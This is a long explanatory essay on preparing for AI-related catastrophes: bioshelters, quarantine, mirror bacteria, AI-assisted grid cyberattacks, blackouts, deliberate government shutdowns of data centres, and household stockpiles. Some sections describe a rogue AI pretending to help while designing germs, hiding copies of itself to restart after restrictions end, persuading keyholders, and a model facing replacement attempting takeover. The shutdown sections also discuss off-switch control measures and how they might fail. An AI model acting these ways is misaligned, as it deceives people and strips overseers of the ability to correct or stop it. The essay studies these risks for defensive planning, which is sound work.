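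*Fønix* (Horn, 2022) set out Horn's original, grander plan for "the ultimate refuge", intended mainly for "non-agentic disasters" and especially for engineered pandemics. His company, also called Fønix, now offers the tent for $39,000. In an early costing, the parts came to about $20,000, with over half of that for the plastic bubble and less than $4,000 for the filters and ducts. Batteries and solar panels, a protective suit and a machine for making the vapour would add about $19,000, and a year's food costs $1,200 per person. A family of four would pay roughly $63,000 for the tent, the extra equipment and a year's food, before buying furniture or drilling a well.

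In August 2025, Business Insider wrote about Horn and an AI researcher it called "Henry", who wanted to build his own bioshelter for under $10,000. Henry thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would start to threaten humanity within a few years. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which summarises the article, reports that he planned to have good filters and three years' food. At Horn's prices, the food for one person would cost $3,600. The rest of the budget would buy filters and a fan for an existing room, but probably not backup power or a proper airlock.

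Forecasts from people who sell shelters are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and Horn has an interest in alarming people. He told Business Insider that AI would make it possible to create mirror bacteria, a particularly dangerous kind of organism, within five to ten years, and his company says on its website that civilisation is creating tools "more powerful than nuclear weapons". The same article covered James Norris, who has built a "survival sanctuary" in Southeast Asia and charges to help others do the same.

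But Horn has also written that shelters are the wrong answer to most pandemics. He thinks other measures protect people better against diseases that spread from person to person, whether fast and obvious or slow and hidden. His tents are meant for mirror bacteria. Horn's view is more believable than the company's advertising because it rules out most of the situations in which a customer might want a tent.

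### How much the filters let through

Filters multiply each other's effect. A good one, known as a HEPA filter, stops at least 99.97% of the particles that reach it, so it passes 3 in 10,000. If a second filter passes 3 in 10,000 of those, only about 9 particles in 100 million get through both. In general, if each filter passes a fraction *p* and there are *n* of them in a row, then the number of particles *N* that reach the people inside is

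*N* = *CVp*<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *C* is the number of particles in each cubic metre of outside air and *V* is the volume of air that the fan supplies.

Horn wants at most a 1% chance that any microbe gets through the filters in a year, which is a very demanding target. He allows each person 40 cubic metres of air a day, so four people need 160, or about two litres a second. Over a year this comes to nearly 60,000 cubic metres, which he rounds up to 100,000. He assumes that each cubic metre contains 10 million microbes, as in the worst dust storms on record, and that a single one could kill everybody inside. The filters would therefore have to stop a trillion microbes.

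| Filters in a row | Share that passes | Microbes getting in over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 million |
| 2 | 9 in 100 million | 90,000 |
| 3 | 27 in a trillion | 27 |
| 4 | 81 in 10,000 trillion | 0.008 |

In theory, four filters meet the target. The nearest real test comes from the Cold War, when plants that handled plutonium cleaned their exhaust air with filters in series. Filters measured at Los Alamos let through one particle in a trillion on average, and one in ten billion at worst. In Horn's dust storm, that would let in one microbe a year on average and a hundred at worst. He is confident that the design can do a hundred times better than the measured average, but he is extrapolating beyond the measurements.

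The multiplication also assumes that all the air goes through the filters. If one part in 10,000 slipped past a badly fitted seal, that leak alone would let in over 1,000 times as many microbes as two good filters would, and a third filter would make almost no difference. Opening a door is worse, because in Horn's dust storm a single litre of unfiltered air would contain 10,000 microbes. The raised pressure helps keep outside air from entering through pinholes, but it drops when someone opens a wide door or the power fails.

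In an ordinary pandemic, the outdoor air is fairly clean and people are the danger. If a share *i* of the population is infected, and *m* people chosen at random enter a shelter, then the chance that at least one of them brings the disease in is

1 − (1 − *i*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

| Share of people infected | Family of 4 | Refuge for 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 14% |
| 1% | 4% | 78% |
| 10% | 34% | almost 100% |

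The figures for a family are somewhat too high, because relatives tend to infect each other and so are often infected together or not at all. Even so, once 1% of the population is infected, a family that enters without quarantine or testing runs a risk several times greater than the 1% that Horn allows for his filters over a year. Delay also raises the risk quickly. If infections double every three days, the infected share of the population grows from 0.1% to 1% in ten days.

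A few weeks of quarantine in separate rooms would catch most infections, but not one that stays hidden for years, as HIV does. Quarantine is also difficult in a tent with two rooms, and few parents would isolate a sick child. The best protection is to enter the shelter before the disease arrives, but that would mean leaving work and school because of an early report that will usually be a false alarm.

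### The price of a large refuge

A refuge meant to save the human species costs far more than a tent. As Horn remembers it, Snyder-Beattie once put the price at $100 million to $300 million. A team later specified an "ultimate bunker", and Horn compared it with the actual costs of similar projects to estimate that it would cost $200 million to $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation.

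The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom because the team had not settled some basic questions. A site beside a dependable river could use hydroelectric power, while a site elsewhere might need a small nuclear reactor. Maintenance is expensive if workers have to change every filter from the inside without letting anything in. The largest cost might be guarding the air intakes against human attackers, which would be unnecessary if the only threat were a germ.

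Whether a refuge is worth the money depends even more on how likely the catastrophe is. One critic of Horn's project assumed that the refuge would cost about $400 million and halve the risk of extinction from a biological disaster between 2031 and 2050. Forecasters' estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply a risk of about 0.0027% for those years, so halving it would lower the chance of extinction by about one in 74,000. That looks like good value by the standards of some charitable funders. But the critic believes the same forecasters overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of about a million, and suspects that they overestimated the biological risk too.

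Snyder-Beattie guesses that the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival is between 1% and 3%, seemingly within the lifetime of people now alive. Halving even the lower figure would cut the risk by half a percentage point, making the same refuge about 370 times as valuable as the forecasters' guess implies. Nobody can tell from past extinctions which of these estimates is closest. The calculation also assumes that a refuge would halve the risk, although nobody has built one.

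### Quarantine on islands and at the South Pole

Isolation has a better record than any purpose-built refuge, because several places have tried it in real epidemics. In 1918, John Poyer, the naval officer who governed American Samoa, learned by radio that a deadly influenza was spreading and put arriving ships under strict quarantine. Samoans patrolled the shore to turn boats away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease.

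New Zealand administered nearby Western Samoa, where officials allowed the steamer *Talune* to dock with sick passengers on board in November 1918. About a fifth of the population died. The two territories had similar people, climates and ways of life, so American Samoa's quarantine almost certainly explains why it fared better. American Samoa had unusual advantages, however. Few ships called, and most families grew or caught their own food. News of the virus also arrived before the virus did, whereas a modern passenger jet can carry an infection to another continent before anyone knows it exists.

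New Zealand's experience a century later shows how isolation works in a country with international trade and travel. In March 2020, the government closed the border to almost everyone except citizens and residents, then ended the spread of Covid at home with a strict lockdown. By mid-August 2021, the country had recorded 26 Covid deaths in a population of five million. The virus still got back in several times. In August 2020 it reappeared in Auckland after 102 days without a known local infection, and investigators never found out how it got in.

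The main weakness was that New Zealand couldn't close its border completely, because its citizens abroad had a right to come home. More than 200,000 people eventually passed through guarded isolation hotels. In July 2021, the virus spread across a corridor in one of those hotels, apparently because the doors of two rooms were open at the same time for a few seconds. The Delta variant arrived with a traveller the following month and spread through Auckland. In October, the government gave up trying to eliminate it. By the end of the year, about 90% of eligible people had received two vaccine doses, so the border controls had saved many lives by delaying the spread, even though they eventually failed.

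Antarctic stations have fewer visitors than any country and still have outbreaks. In December 2020, 36 people connected with a Chilean base tested positive for Covid. A year later, the disease infected about two-thirds of the 25 workers at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, although they were vaccinated and had been tested and quarantined on the way. In 1969, six of the twelve men spending the winter at a British base on Adelaide Island came down with colds after 17 weeks without any outside contact. Someone may have carried the virus all that time without symptoms, or it may have survived on some object. If either explanation is right, a few weeks of quarantine may not be enough to protect a refuge.

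These cases suggest that distance usually delays infection rather than preventing it permanently, and that the delay is most useful if somebody develops a vaccine in the meantime. They are less informative about a disease that kills most of the people it infects. The inhabitants would probably be more careful than they were with Covid, but each mistake would be far deadlier.

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 independent island states with more than 250,000 people each. One of the researchers told *North & South*, a New Zealand magazine, that they had looked at 13 variables, including self-sufficiency in food and energy, location and social cohesion. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland ranked highest. Their later work, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, used 14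 international indices and considered how the islands had coped early in the Covid pandemic. On a scale from 0 to 1, Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

The scores depend on which indices the researchers chose and how they weighted them, and are not probabilities of survival. In their first paper, Boyd and Wilson left open whether a country could close its border quickly enough, which may matter more than anything in the index. They also wondered whether part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might be easier to protect than the whole, and how the inhabitants would feel about being chosen. The researcher told North & South that they had planned for complete closure and had not foreseen the isolation hotels, where much of the trouble later started.

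An island also has to support itself for as long as its border stays shut. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, found that New Zealand has a precarious energy supply and cannot make some essential components, so its society could break down rapidly if trade collapsed. A pandemic that killed most people elsewhere would also stop the ships. No modern island state has tried closing its border to goods as well as people. New Zealand imported fuel, medicines and eventually vaccines during the isolation that began in 2020.

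### Protecting everyone where they live

Snyder-Beattie's "four pillars" proposal would protect people where they are instead of moving them into shelters. The pillars are masks, clean air in buildings, early detection, and medicines or vaccines. He describes the first three mainly as ways to gain time for the fourth. Without that time, a vaccine could arrive too late. Vaccine developers hope one day to produce a new vaccine within 100 days, but the omicron variant of Covid infected roughly 80% of China's population in six weeks.

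The masks are reusable rubber-like respirators that seal against the face. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, each one filters out about 99% of particles, needs new filters after six months and keeps for around 20 years in storage. If the masks also filter exhaled air, then when two wearers meet, each mask cuts the dose by a factor of 100 and the two together cut it by a factor of 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles.

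Such masks were selling for about $50, but he is fairly confident that mass production would bring the price down to $10, or 50 cents per person for each year of protection. Thirty million masks for the workers who keep power, water and food going in the United States would cost $300 million, and one for every American would cost about $3.4 billion. Bioshelters for the same population would cost around $2.6 trillion at Horn's lowest estimate for materials, about $7,700 per person. A single Fønix tent costs as much as 3,900 masks.

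Masks protect only those who wear them properly. Beards break the seal, talking is difficult, and moisture collects inside. Snyder-Beattie admits that he had not worn one for a full working week. People who refuse to wear masks can keep an epidemic going among themselves. If each patient would normally infect 15 others and a tenth of the population never wears a mask, each infected refuser would infect about 1.5 other refusers. But a neighbour in a well-fitting mask would breathe in only a hundredth of the dose that an unmasked person would. A mechanical filter works much the same whatever the germ's genes are, so it should still work against a germ designed to evade a vaccine.

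People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean air indoors. One cheap option is a vapour of propylene glycol or a related chemical, which theatres use in fog machines. It damages and dries out germs at concentrations too low to see. Experiments in the 1940s reported up to a 10,000-fold reduction in germs in still air, but Snyder-Beattie expects about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, because fresh air keeps replacing the treated air. He considers the vapour very safe but wants more studies of long exposure.

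A household could also build a rough bioshelter from equipment it already has. About 60% of American houses have a heating fan strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and fibreglass insulation might serve as filter material if proper filters ran out. Laboratories already use a similar method, keeping mice with no working immune system alive behind plastic sheets and filters, and such a mouse costs only about ten times as much as an ordinary one. But nobody had tested the household version. Snyder-Beattie complained that nobody in the world was working on it full-time, and he wanted a team to spend two years finding out what works and writing a guide.

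How early these measures can start depends on how soon the pathogen is detected. Hospitals notice clusters of strange symptoms, but a pathogen that caused no symptoms for years could spread unseen, as HIV did for decades. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, therefore looks for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage from more than 20 sites in the United States. By the end of 2025, it expected to be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of the population had caught it. Snyder-Beattie called this "not very good". Detecting the pathogen when only 0.1% were infected would mean analysing about ten times as much material, at about ten times the cost. If the warning came at 1%, entering a private shelter would already carry a risk of a few per cent.

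Snyder-Beattie was recruiting staff for the plan in the same interview, and he says much of it works only in theory. The plan also assumes that the attack stops. He expects the rest of the world to deal quickly with a state or terrorist group that released a plague. An AI spread over many servers might be harder to stop, and it could keep designing new germs while pretending to help with the response. Cyberattacks on the power supply would also make everything harder.

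AI is a reason to stockpile early. Designing a germ is largely information work, which AI does quickly, while masks and filters have to be manufactured. A hostile AI could therefore prepare an attack before a friendly AI, even a more capable one, had organised the defence. If people already had masks at home, their protection would not depend on the friendly AI acting first. Clean air and masks would also protect people against influenza and the next natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if no AI-assisted attack came.

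A private shelter depends on these public measures more than its owner may realise. The fan needs electricity day and night, and Horn's basic plan assumes the government will protect the workers who supply it.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which Horn designed his tents for, are the hardest case. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. Nobody has made one, though several laboratories were interested in trying until scientists looked closely at the risks.

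Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The bacterium could not digest most of what is in a human body, but some nutrients in the blood have no handedness and might be enough for it to multiply. Many animals and plants probably have the same weakness. Snyder-Beattie imagines tiny amounts of mirror bacteria almost everywhere, with people living as if they had no immune system. He does not expect the bacteria to take over the soil or the sea, where they would also have disadvantages.

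An ordinary pandemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. Mirror bacteria could go on living in forests, soil and insects after every infected person had died or recovered, so a family that stayed inside for three years might face the same danger when it came out.

Antibiotics would offer very limited protection. Even if the United States devoted its entire antibiotic production to the problem, including the drugs it makes for farm animals, it could supply only about a tenth of its population. Those people would have to take the drugs every day for life, and no amount would save the forests or the crops. A vaccine might be possible, but it would need to be a special type.

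The risk from mirror bacteria is uncertain. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that if someone released them tomorrow, the chance of a catastrophe would be more than 10% but probably not more than 80%. He once put the risk of human extinction from them at 1% to 2%, but lowered it to perhaps 0.25% after nearly all the scientists in the field, including most of those who had wanted to build such organisms, agreed that nobody should. He worries that research will continue right up to what is forbidden and that AI will later make the last steps easy.

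The protection people would need depends mainly on the concentration of bacteria outdoors. At Horn's figure of 10 million per cubic metre, a shelter would need four filters. Going outside would be close to suicidal, because even the best protective suits he has found, which cut exposure by about 50,000 times, would let in roughly 200 bacteria an hour. If the air held only one bacterium per cubic metre, two filters would protect the shelter about as well. A worker wearing a respirator in that air for an eight-hour shift, breathing about 10 cubic metres, would inhale about one bacterium every ten days. Nobody knows whether a single bacterium would be enough to kill.

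The defenders' only possible advantage is time. A bacterium that infects only plants can take more than a year to cross an orchard, although insects, birds and travellers would carry mirror bacteria much faster. Horn therefore thinks governments need not build the shelters now. They could test a design, make sure factories were ready to produce it, and start building when the threat became real. That would cost far less than keeping thousands of empty tents in good repair, but it would work only if governments noticed the danger early and acted on it.

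The number of shelters would also matter. Horn suggests that a few hundred might keep enough people alive for the species to continue. Doubling that number would add little, because a thousand survivors could no more make filters, fans and medicines than five hundred could. The next big gain would come only with enough skilled people to run an industrial society indoors. He accepts that shelters alone would mainly keep people alive until someone found a way to live outside again. Placing them around laboratories and drug factories would do more good than scattering them across private gardens, because the people inside could work on a cure. Without a cure, a family alone in a tent would run out of food and replacement filters while the bacteria were still outside.

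## Failure of power, food and networks, and deliberate emergency shutdowns

A power failure would stop the fan in a bioshelter, as well as the pumps, tills and refrigerators that everyone else relies on. AI could lead to a long outage in three ways. People could use AI to attack power stations or networks. An AI system that nobody controlled could disrupt them itself. Or a government could shut down data centres, networks or the power supply to stop such a system.

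A household might not be able to tell on the first evening whether an outage came from an attack, an AI system taking over the controls, or a government shutdown, but these outages could last for very different lengths of time. After an attack, engineers have to repair the damage. If an AI system has taken over the controls, the equipment may work perfectly, but people can't use it until they regain control. After a government shutdown, most equipment still works, and the outage lasts until officials feel sure they can switch it back on.

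Unlike human attackers, an AI system that still relied on people to run its power stations would gain little by blacking out a continent. It might instead cut off particular hospitals, banks or military bases while keeping its data centres supplied. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by RAND, in which players acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

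Precautionary shutdowns can also cause shortages. In May 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut down the pipeline in case the attack spread to it. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel.

### Attacks with AI's help

Cyberattacks have so far caused only short blackouts. In December 2015, hackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what such attacks achieve, and that AI will ease that shortage.

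The best evidence for that comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network it had built, without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, this one, called Zero Energy, contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand such networks would cost about $170,000, far less than a team of human experts.

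Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Opening an electricity company's circuit breakers also takes more than breaking into its network. On that point, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an Anthropic model completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries.

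Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, believes AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. Many industrial plants cannot install a security fix within three days, so Ampyx Cyber advises them to take their controls off the public internet, an old precaution that should still help.

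An AI-assisted attack that blacks out a city for a day is therefore quite plausible. A national blackout lasting weeks would be much harder to cause, because the attackers would have to hit many companies at once, and either destroy equipment or stop crews from working the switches by hand. Zero Energy tested neither, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

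### How a blackout spreads

A power failure spreads to other services as their batteries, tanks and stocks run down. The table gives typical times for a rich country, though they vary a good deal from place to place.

| Time without power | What fails |
|---|---|
| At once | Card payments, fuel pumps, lifts, electric trains, water on the upper floors of tall buildings |
| 4 to 8 hours | Food in refrigerators, many mobile phone masts |
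| 1 to 2 days | Tap water in places that depend on pumps, food in freezers |
| 2 to 4 days | Hospital generators without fresh fuel, the shelves of many food shops |
| About a week | Most pharmacies, dialysis and hospital care |
| Months | Supplies of fertiliser, pesticides and spare parts |

These failures make one another worse. A hospital generator needs diesel, which arrives by lorry, and the depot that fills the lorry needs electricity for its pumps. To restart a grid, engineers first start a few power stations that don't need outside electricity, then connect the others step by step. They need telephones to coordinate this, so the work gets harder as the phone network's batteries run out. In 2011, the German parliament's technology assessment office concluded that in a widespread blackout, medical care would largely collapse within a week, even with intensive help from the surrounding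 region.

Engineers can often restore an undamaged grid quickly. Spain and Portugal lost power just after midday on 28 April 2025, and nearly all customers had it back by the next morning. By the end of 2026, Great Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand within a day of a total failure and all of it within five days.

Power takes far longer to restore when equipment is damaged. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the last customers waited about 11 months, even though the rest of the United States could send crews and parts. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) note in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that large transformers currently take 12 to 24 months to make and are often built to order. If many countries needed them at once, some would wait even longer.

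### Farming without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure through a cyberattack, a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or an extreme pandemic. Four of the five authors belong to the research group Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

Researchers compared maps of crop yields from around 2010 with maps of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, soil and climate, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each affects yields. They then removed the inputs that depend on industry from the model. In the first year of their scenario, irrigation that relies on powered pumps stops and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but there is enough diesel to run the tractors. From the second year, the diesel and chemicals are gone, and farmers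 rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most on the most industrialised farmland, by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe, compared with an average of about 26% in Africa over the two phases. Real losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out seeds and skills, and many farmers in rich countries buy new seed every year and have never worked with oxen. An earlier estimate put the fall at 60%. However, the model assumes that the entire world loses its industry and repairs none of it for more than a year, which neither a regional attack nor a short shutdown would cause.

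The world's food reserves would last four to seven months. If the first harvest were 30% smaller, the shortfall would be less than four months' supply, which the reserves could cover. People would still go hungry in the first weeks if nobody could move the food or pay for it.

After that the reserves would be gone, but people could eat crops that now feed livestock. By a common estimate, people eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly, and most of the rest goes to animals. If harvests fell by 45% and people ate everything themselves, they would have roughly as many calories from plants as they do now, with very little meat or milk. That would require slaughtering most farm animals and sharing food fairly evenly between countries, but governments tend to ban exports when they fear a shortage. According to ALLFED's summary of another study, *Food trade disruption after global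 catastrophes*, smaller harvests after a loss of infrastructure would probably disrupt trade less than those after a loss of sunlight, as in a nuclear winter. But that comparison is about the effect of yields, and a blackout would also stop ports and payments.

Someone who spent a year in a well-supplied bunker during such a collapse would come out just as stocks of diesel and fertiliser ran out. Farmland, seeds and hand tools would then be more useful than the bunker.

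### Switching things off on purpose

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on the difference between these two cases. If regaining control is impossible, no response will work, so anything useful has to be done beforehand. If it is possible but extremely costly, governments can attack what the AI systems depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

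The measures fall into three classes. The mildest affects at most a single data centre. The next shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the internet, which could break supply chains within days. In the most severe, governments switch off power and production over large areas, which Gruetzemacher expects to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve this for a threat that was about to disempower humanity.

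Some losses of control would be accidents, for example when many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash, because the danger ends once the systems are disconnected. If a system were actively resisting, officials would instead increase the pressure in steps and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

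Confirming that no copies of the AI system remain could take a long time. A capable system might hide copies on phones and home computers, along with a program that monitored the news and restarted them when the restrictions ended. The surest remedy would be to leave networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. A shutdown could therefore last much longer than the attack that prompted it, and nobody could tell households in advance how many days to prepare for.

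The most drastic options might not even work. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world:

- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out pulses that damage electronics. By Vermeer's rough figures, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, the power grid would probably suffer badly, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
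- **A global internet shutdown** would be very hard to complete, because the network has so many alternative routes. It would contain the AI at best, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.
- **Specialised AI programs** could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these relatively more promising, but they do not exist yet and might themselves escape control.

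He concludes that none of these is reliable, that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which could work well early on, while the system was still in a few known places.

Gruetzemacher proposes resilience, meaning a society's ability to keep people alive and recover after its normal systems fail. One kind keeps a shutdown possible. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment that people control. Power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker can bypass, and two people might have to be present to restart them. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that bind even a superintelligence, so they protect well against an AI that breaks codes. As Gruetzemacher recognises,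 they are weaker against an AI that persuades the people holding the keys.

The other kind of resilience makes a shutdown survivable, through stores of food and medicine and backup supplies of power. Officials might hesitate to order a blackout that could kill millions of people when the threat might be a false alarm. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *H* the number of people it would kill, *e* the share of those deaths that a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. Judged by deaths alone, ordering it makes sense if

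*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

Suppose an AI would kill a billion people and a shutdown would prevent half of those deaths. If the shutdown itself would kill 50 million, officials should be at least 10% sure that the threat is real before ordering it. If stockpiles cut the shutdown's death toll to 5 million, 1% is enough. Preparation can therefore make a shutdown easier to order in time.

It would also make false alarms more frequent. An official who always acted on a 1% probability would be wrong 99 times in 100, and the public would not tolerate that for long. Gruetzemacher wants extremely reliable confirmation before anyone orders the most severe measures, but admits it may not come in time.

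Backup generators and batteries keep both hospitals and data centres running when the grid fails. A government that wanted to be able to cut off an AI's electricity would therefore have to make homes and clinics less dependent on the grid without doing the same for data centres.

### Whether preparation would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher argues that both kinds of resilience would also deter an AI system from trying to seize control, by making its plans more complicated and less certain to succeed. Buterin made a similar case for defences against germs. The effect depends on what the system expects to happen if it doesn't try. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and not trying at *w*. It would gain by trying if its chance of success were greater than *w*.

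If resilience cut the chance of success from 50% to 20%, it would deter a system with a *w* between 0.2 and 0.5. A system with a higher *w* would not have tried anyway, and one with a lower *w* would still try. Gruetzemacher's paper mentions systems that know they will soon be replaced and may take significant risks. Such a system might have a *w* close to zero, and it would not be unusual, because AI companies release new models every few months.

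A threat to black out one's own country also has to be believable. Stockpiles help, but a government that explained its plans to make the threat believable would show the system what to prepare for. The system could wait until people let the stockpiles run down, or attack the off switches first. Vermeer leaves deterrence out of his analysis, and Gruetzemacher cites no case of an AI that held back because of such preparations. Deterrence may be an added benefit, but the food and the off switches have to be worth having without it.

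### What households can store

Official advice on emergency supplies ranges from three days' worth to two weeks', a wider variation than in people's physical needs. In March 2025, the European Commission called for everyone in the EU to be able to manage without help for at least three days. Finland and Denmark also advise three days, Sweden and Norway a week, and Germany up to ten days. The US states of Washington and Oregon, which expect a huge earthquake, advise two weeks.

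| Supplies for | A failure they would cover | A failure they would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal | A five-day restart of the British grid |
| 7 to 10 days | A five-day restart, with some time for shops to restock | A two-week shutdown of power and networks |
| 14 days | A two-week shutdown | Months of repairs, as in Puerto Rico |

The advice assumes that outside help will arrive or services will return. After an ordinary disaster, three days' supplies give the authorities time to organise deliveries of water and food. A shutdown to stop an AI could affect many countries at once and leave none of them with much to spare, so the two-week figure suits this danger better.

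Two weeks of supplies take up little space. Sweden recommends three litres of water per person a day, so four people need 168 litres, or 17 ten-litre containers. They also need about 40 kilograms of dry food, including some they can eat without cooking, as well as a battery radio and cash in small notes, since phones and cards may fail on the first day.

Medicine is harder to stockpile, because pharmacies and insurers often limit how much a patient can have at once. Most insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, so a diabetic with a month's supply could get through two weeks without a refrigerator. Someone who depends on dialysis could not prepare at home in the same way and would need a clinic with its own power and water.

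Backup electricity is very useful for small devices. A one-kilowatt-hour portable battery could charge a phone about 60 times or run a 40-watt breathing machine for roughly 25 hours. It would run a 300-watt oxygen concentrator for little more than three hours, and a two-kilowatt heater for half an hour. Keeping warm therefore takes blankets, a single well-insulated room, and a wood stove if the house has one. Gas boilers usually need electricity too, and Gruetzemacher warns that gas supplies could be particularly vulnerable in cold places in midwinter.

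In past blackouts, people needed warmth, safe ventilation and medical care more than concrete walls. Texas counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 winter storm that cut power across the state. Cold killed 161 people, existing illnesses that got worse killed 25, and carbon monoxide poisoning, which often happens when people run generators or burn charcoal indoors, killed 19. After Hurricane Maria, a Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households in Puerto Rico attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

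An underground shelter can be a disadvantage in a blackout because it needs electricity for light and usually for ventilation and drainage, while people in a house can open a window. Its fairly steady temperature helps in a severe winter or a heatwave, but an ordinary cellar has the same advantage. Walls and locks would matter more if the shortage led to violence.

Household supplies also help people who have none. If two-thirds of homes in a city of a million can manage for two weeks, the authorities have to bring water and food to about 330,000 people instead of a million, and can start with the old and the sick. Fewer people would then die in a shutdown, which lowers *C* in the calculation above. Each family that stores food and water therefore makes it slightly easier for a government to switch off a dangerous AI. A sealed bunker has the same effect only for as long as its food and water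 last.

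## Social unrest and conflict over AI

Blackouts and empty shops can turn people against one another. People are a much weaker threat than a superintelligence because they get tired, have families to go home to, and mostly can't get through a steel door. Even A. Nobody, who expects an AGI to hunt down everyone in a bunker, believes the very rich are usually right to think that bunkers, islands and security staff would get them through other disasters.

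The threat from other people could come from a lone attacker, a crowd, a district's starving residents or an air force, and the same building will not keep all of them out.

| Danger | How long it might last | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted violence against AI figures | Minutes | Guards, cameras, a private home address |
| Riots or crime after job losses | Days | A locked house away from the trouble, with some food |
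| Breakdown of public order | Months or years | Remote land that can feed people, and allies to defend it |
| States seizing or attacking AI projects | One night, or a whole war | A hardened laboratory with an army behind it |

A guarded house in San Francisco offers little protection once the city's police have stopped coming to work. A chief executive who still has to go to the office can't rely on a farm in New Zealand either, because it protects only the people who are there.

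### Anger about AI

Fear of a backlash against automation predates ChatGPT, as Reid Hoffman's remarks to Evan Osnos in 2017 showed. Robert Dugger, a retired hedge-fund partner, told Osnos that everyone in finance knew somebody who feared something like the Russian Revolution. Robert Johnson, who had worked for George Soros's fund, blamed inequality, noting that 25 hedge-fund managers earned more than all the kindergarten teachers in America combined. Osnos's survivalists ranged from Silicon Valley to Wall Street (SFist, 2017), but they were still a small, nervous group describing a mood.

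By 2026 many more people were uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly. The evidence that AI is taking jobs is more mixed. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers, but no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, suggests that beliefs about AI's effect on employment may drive violence more than the actual effect.

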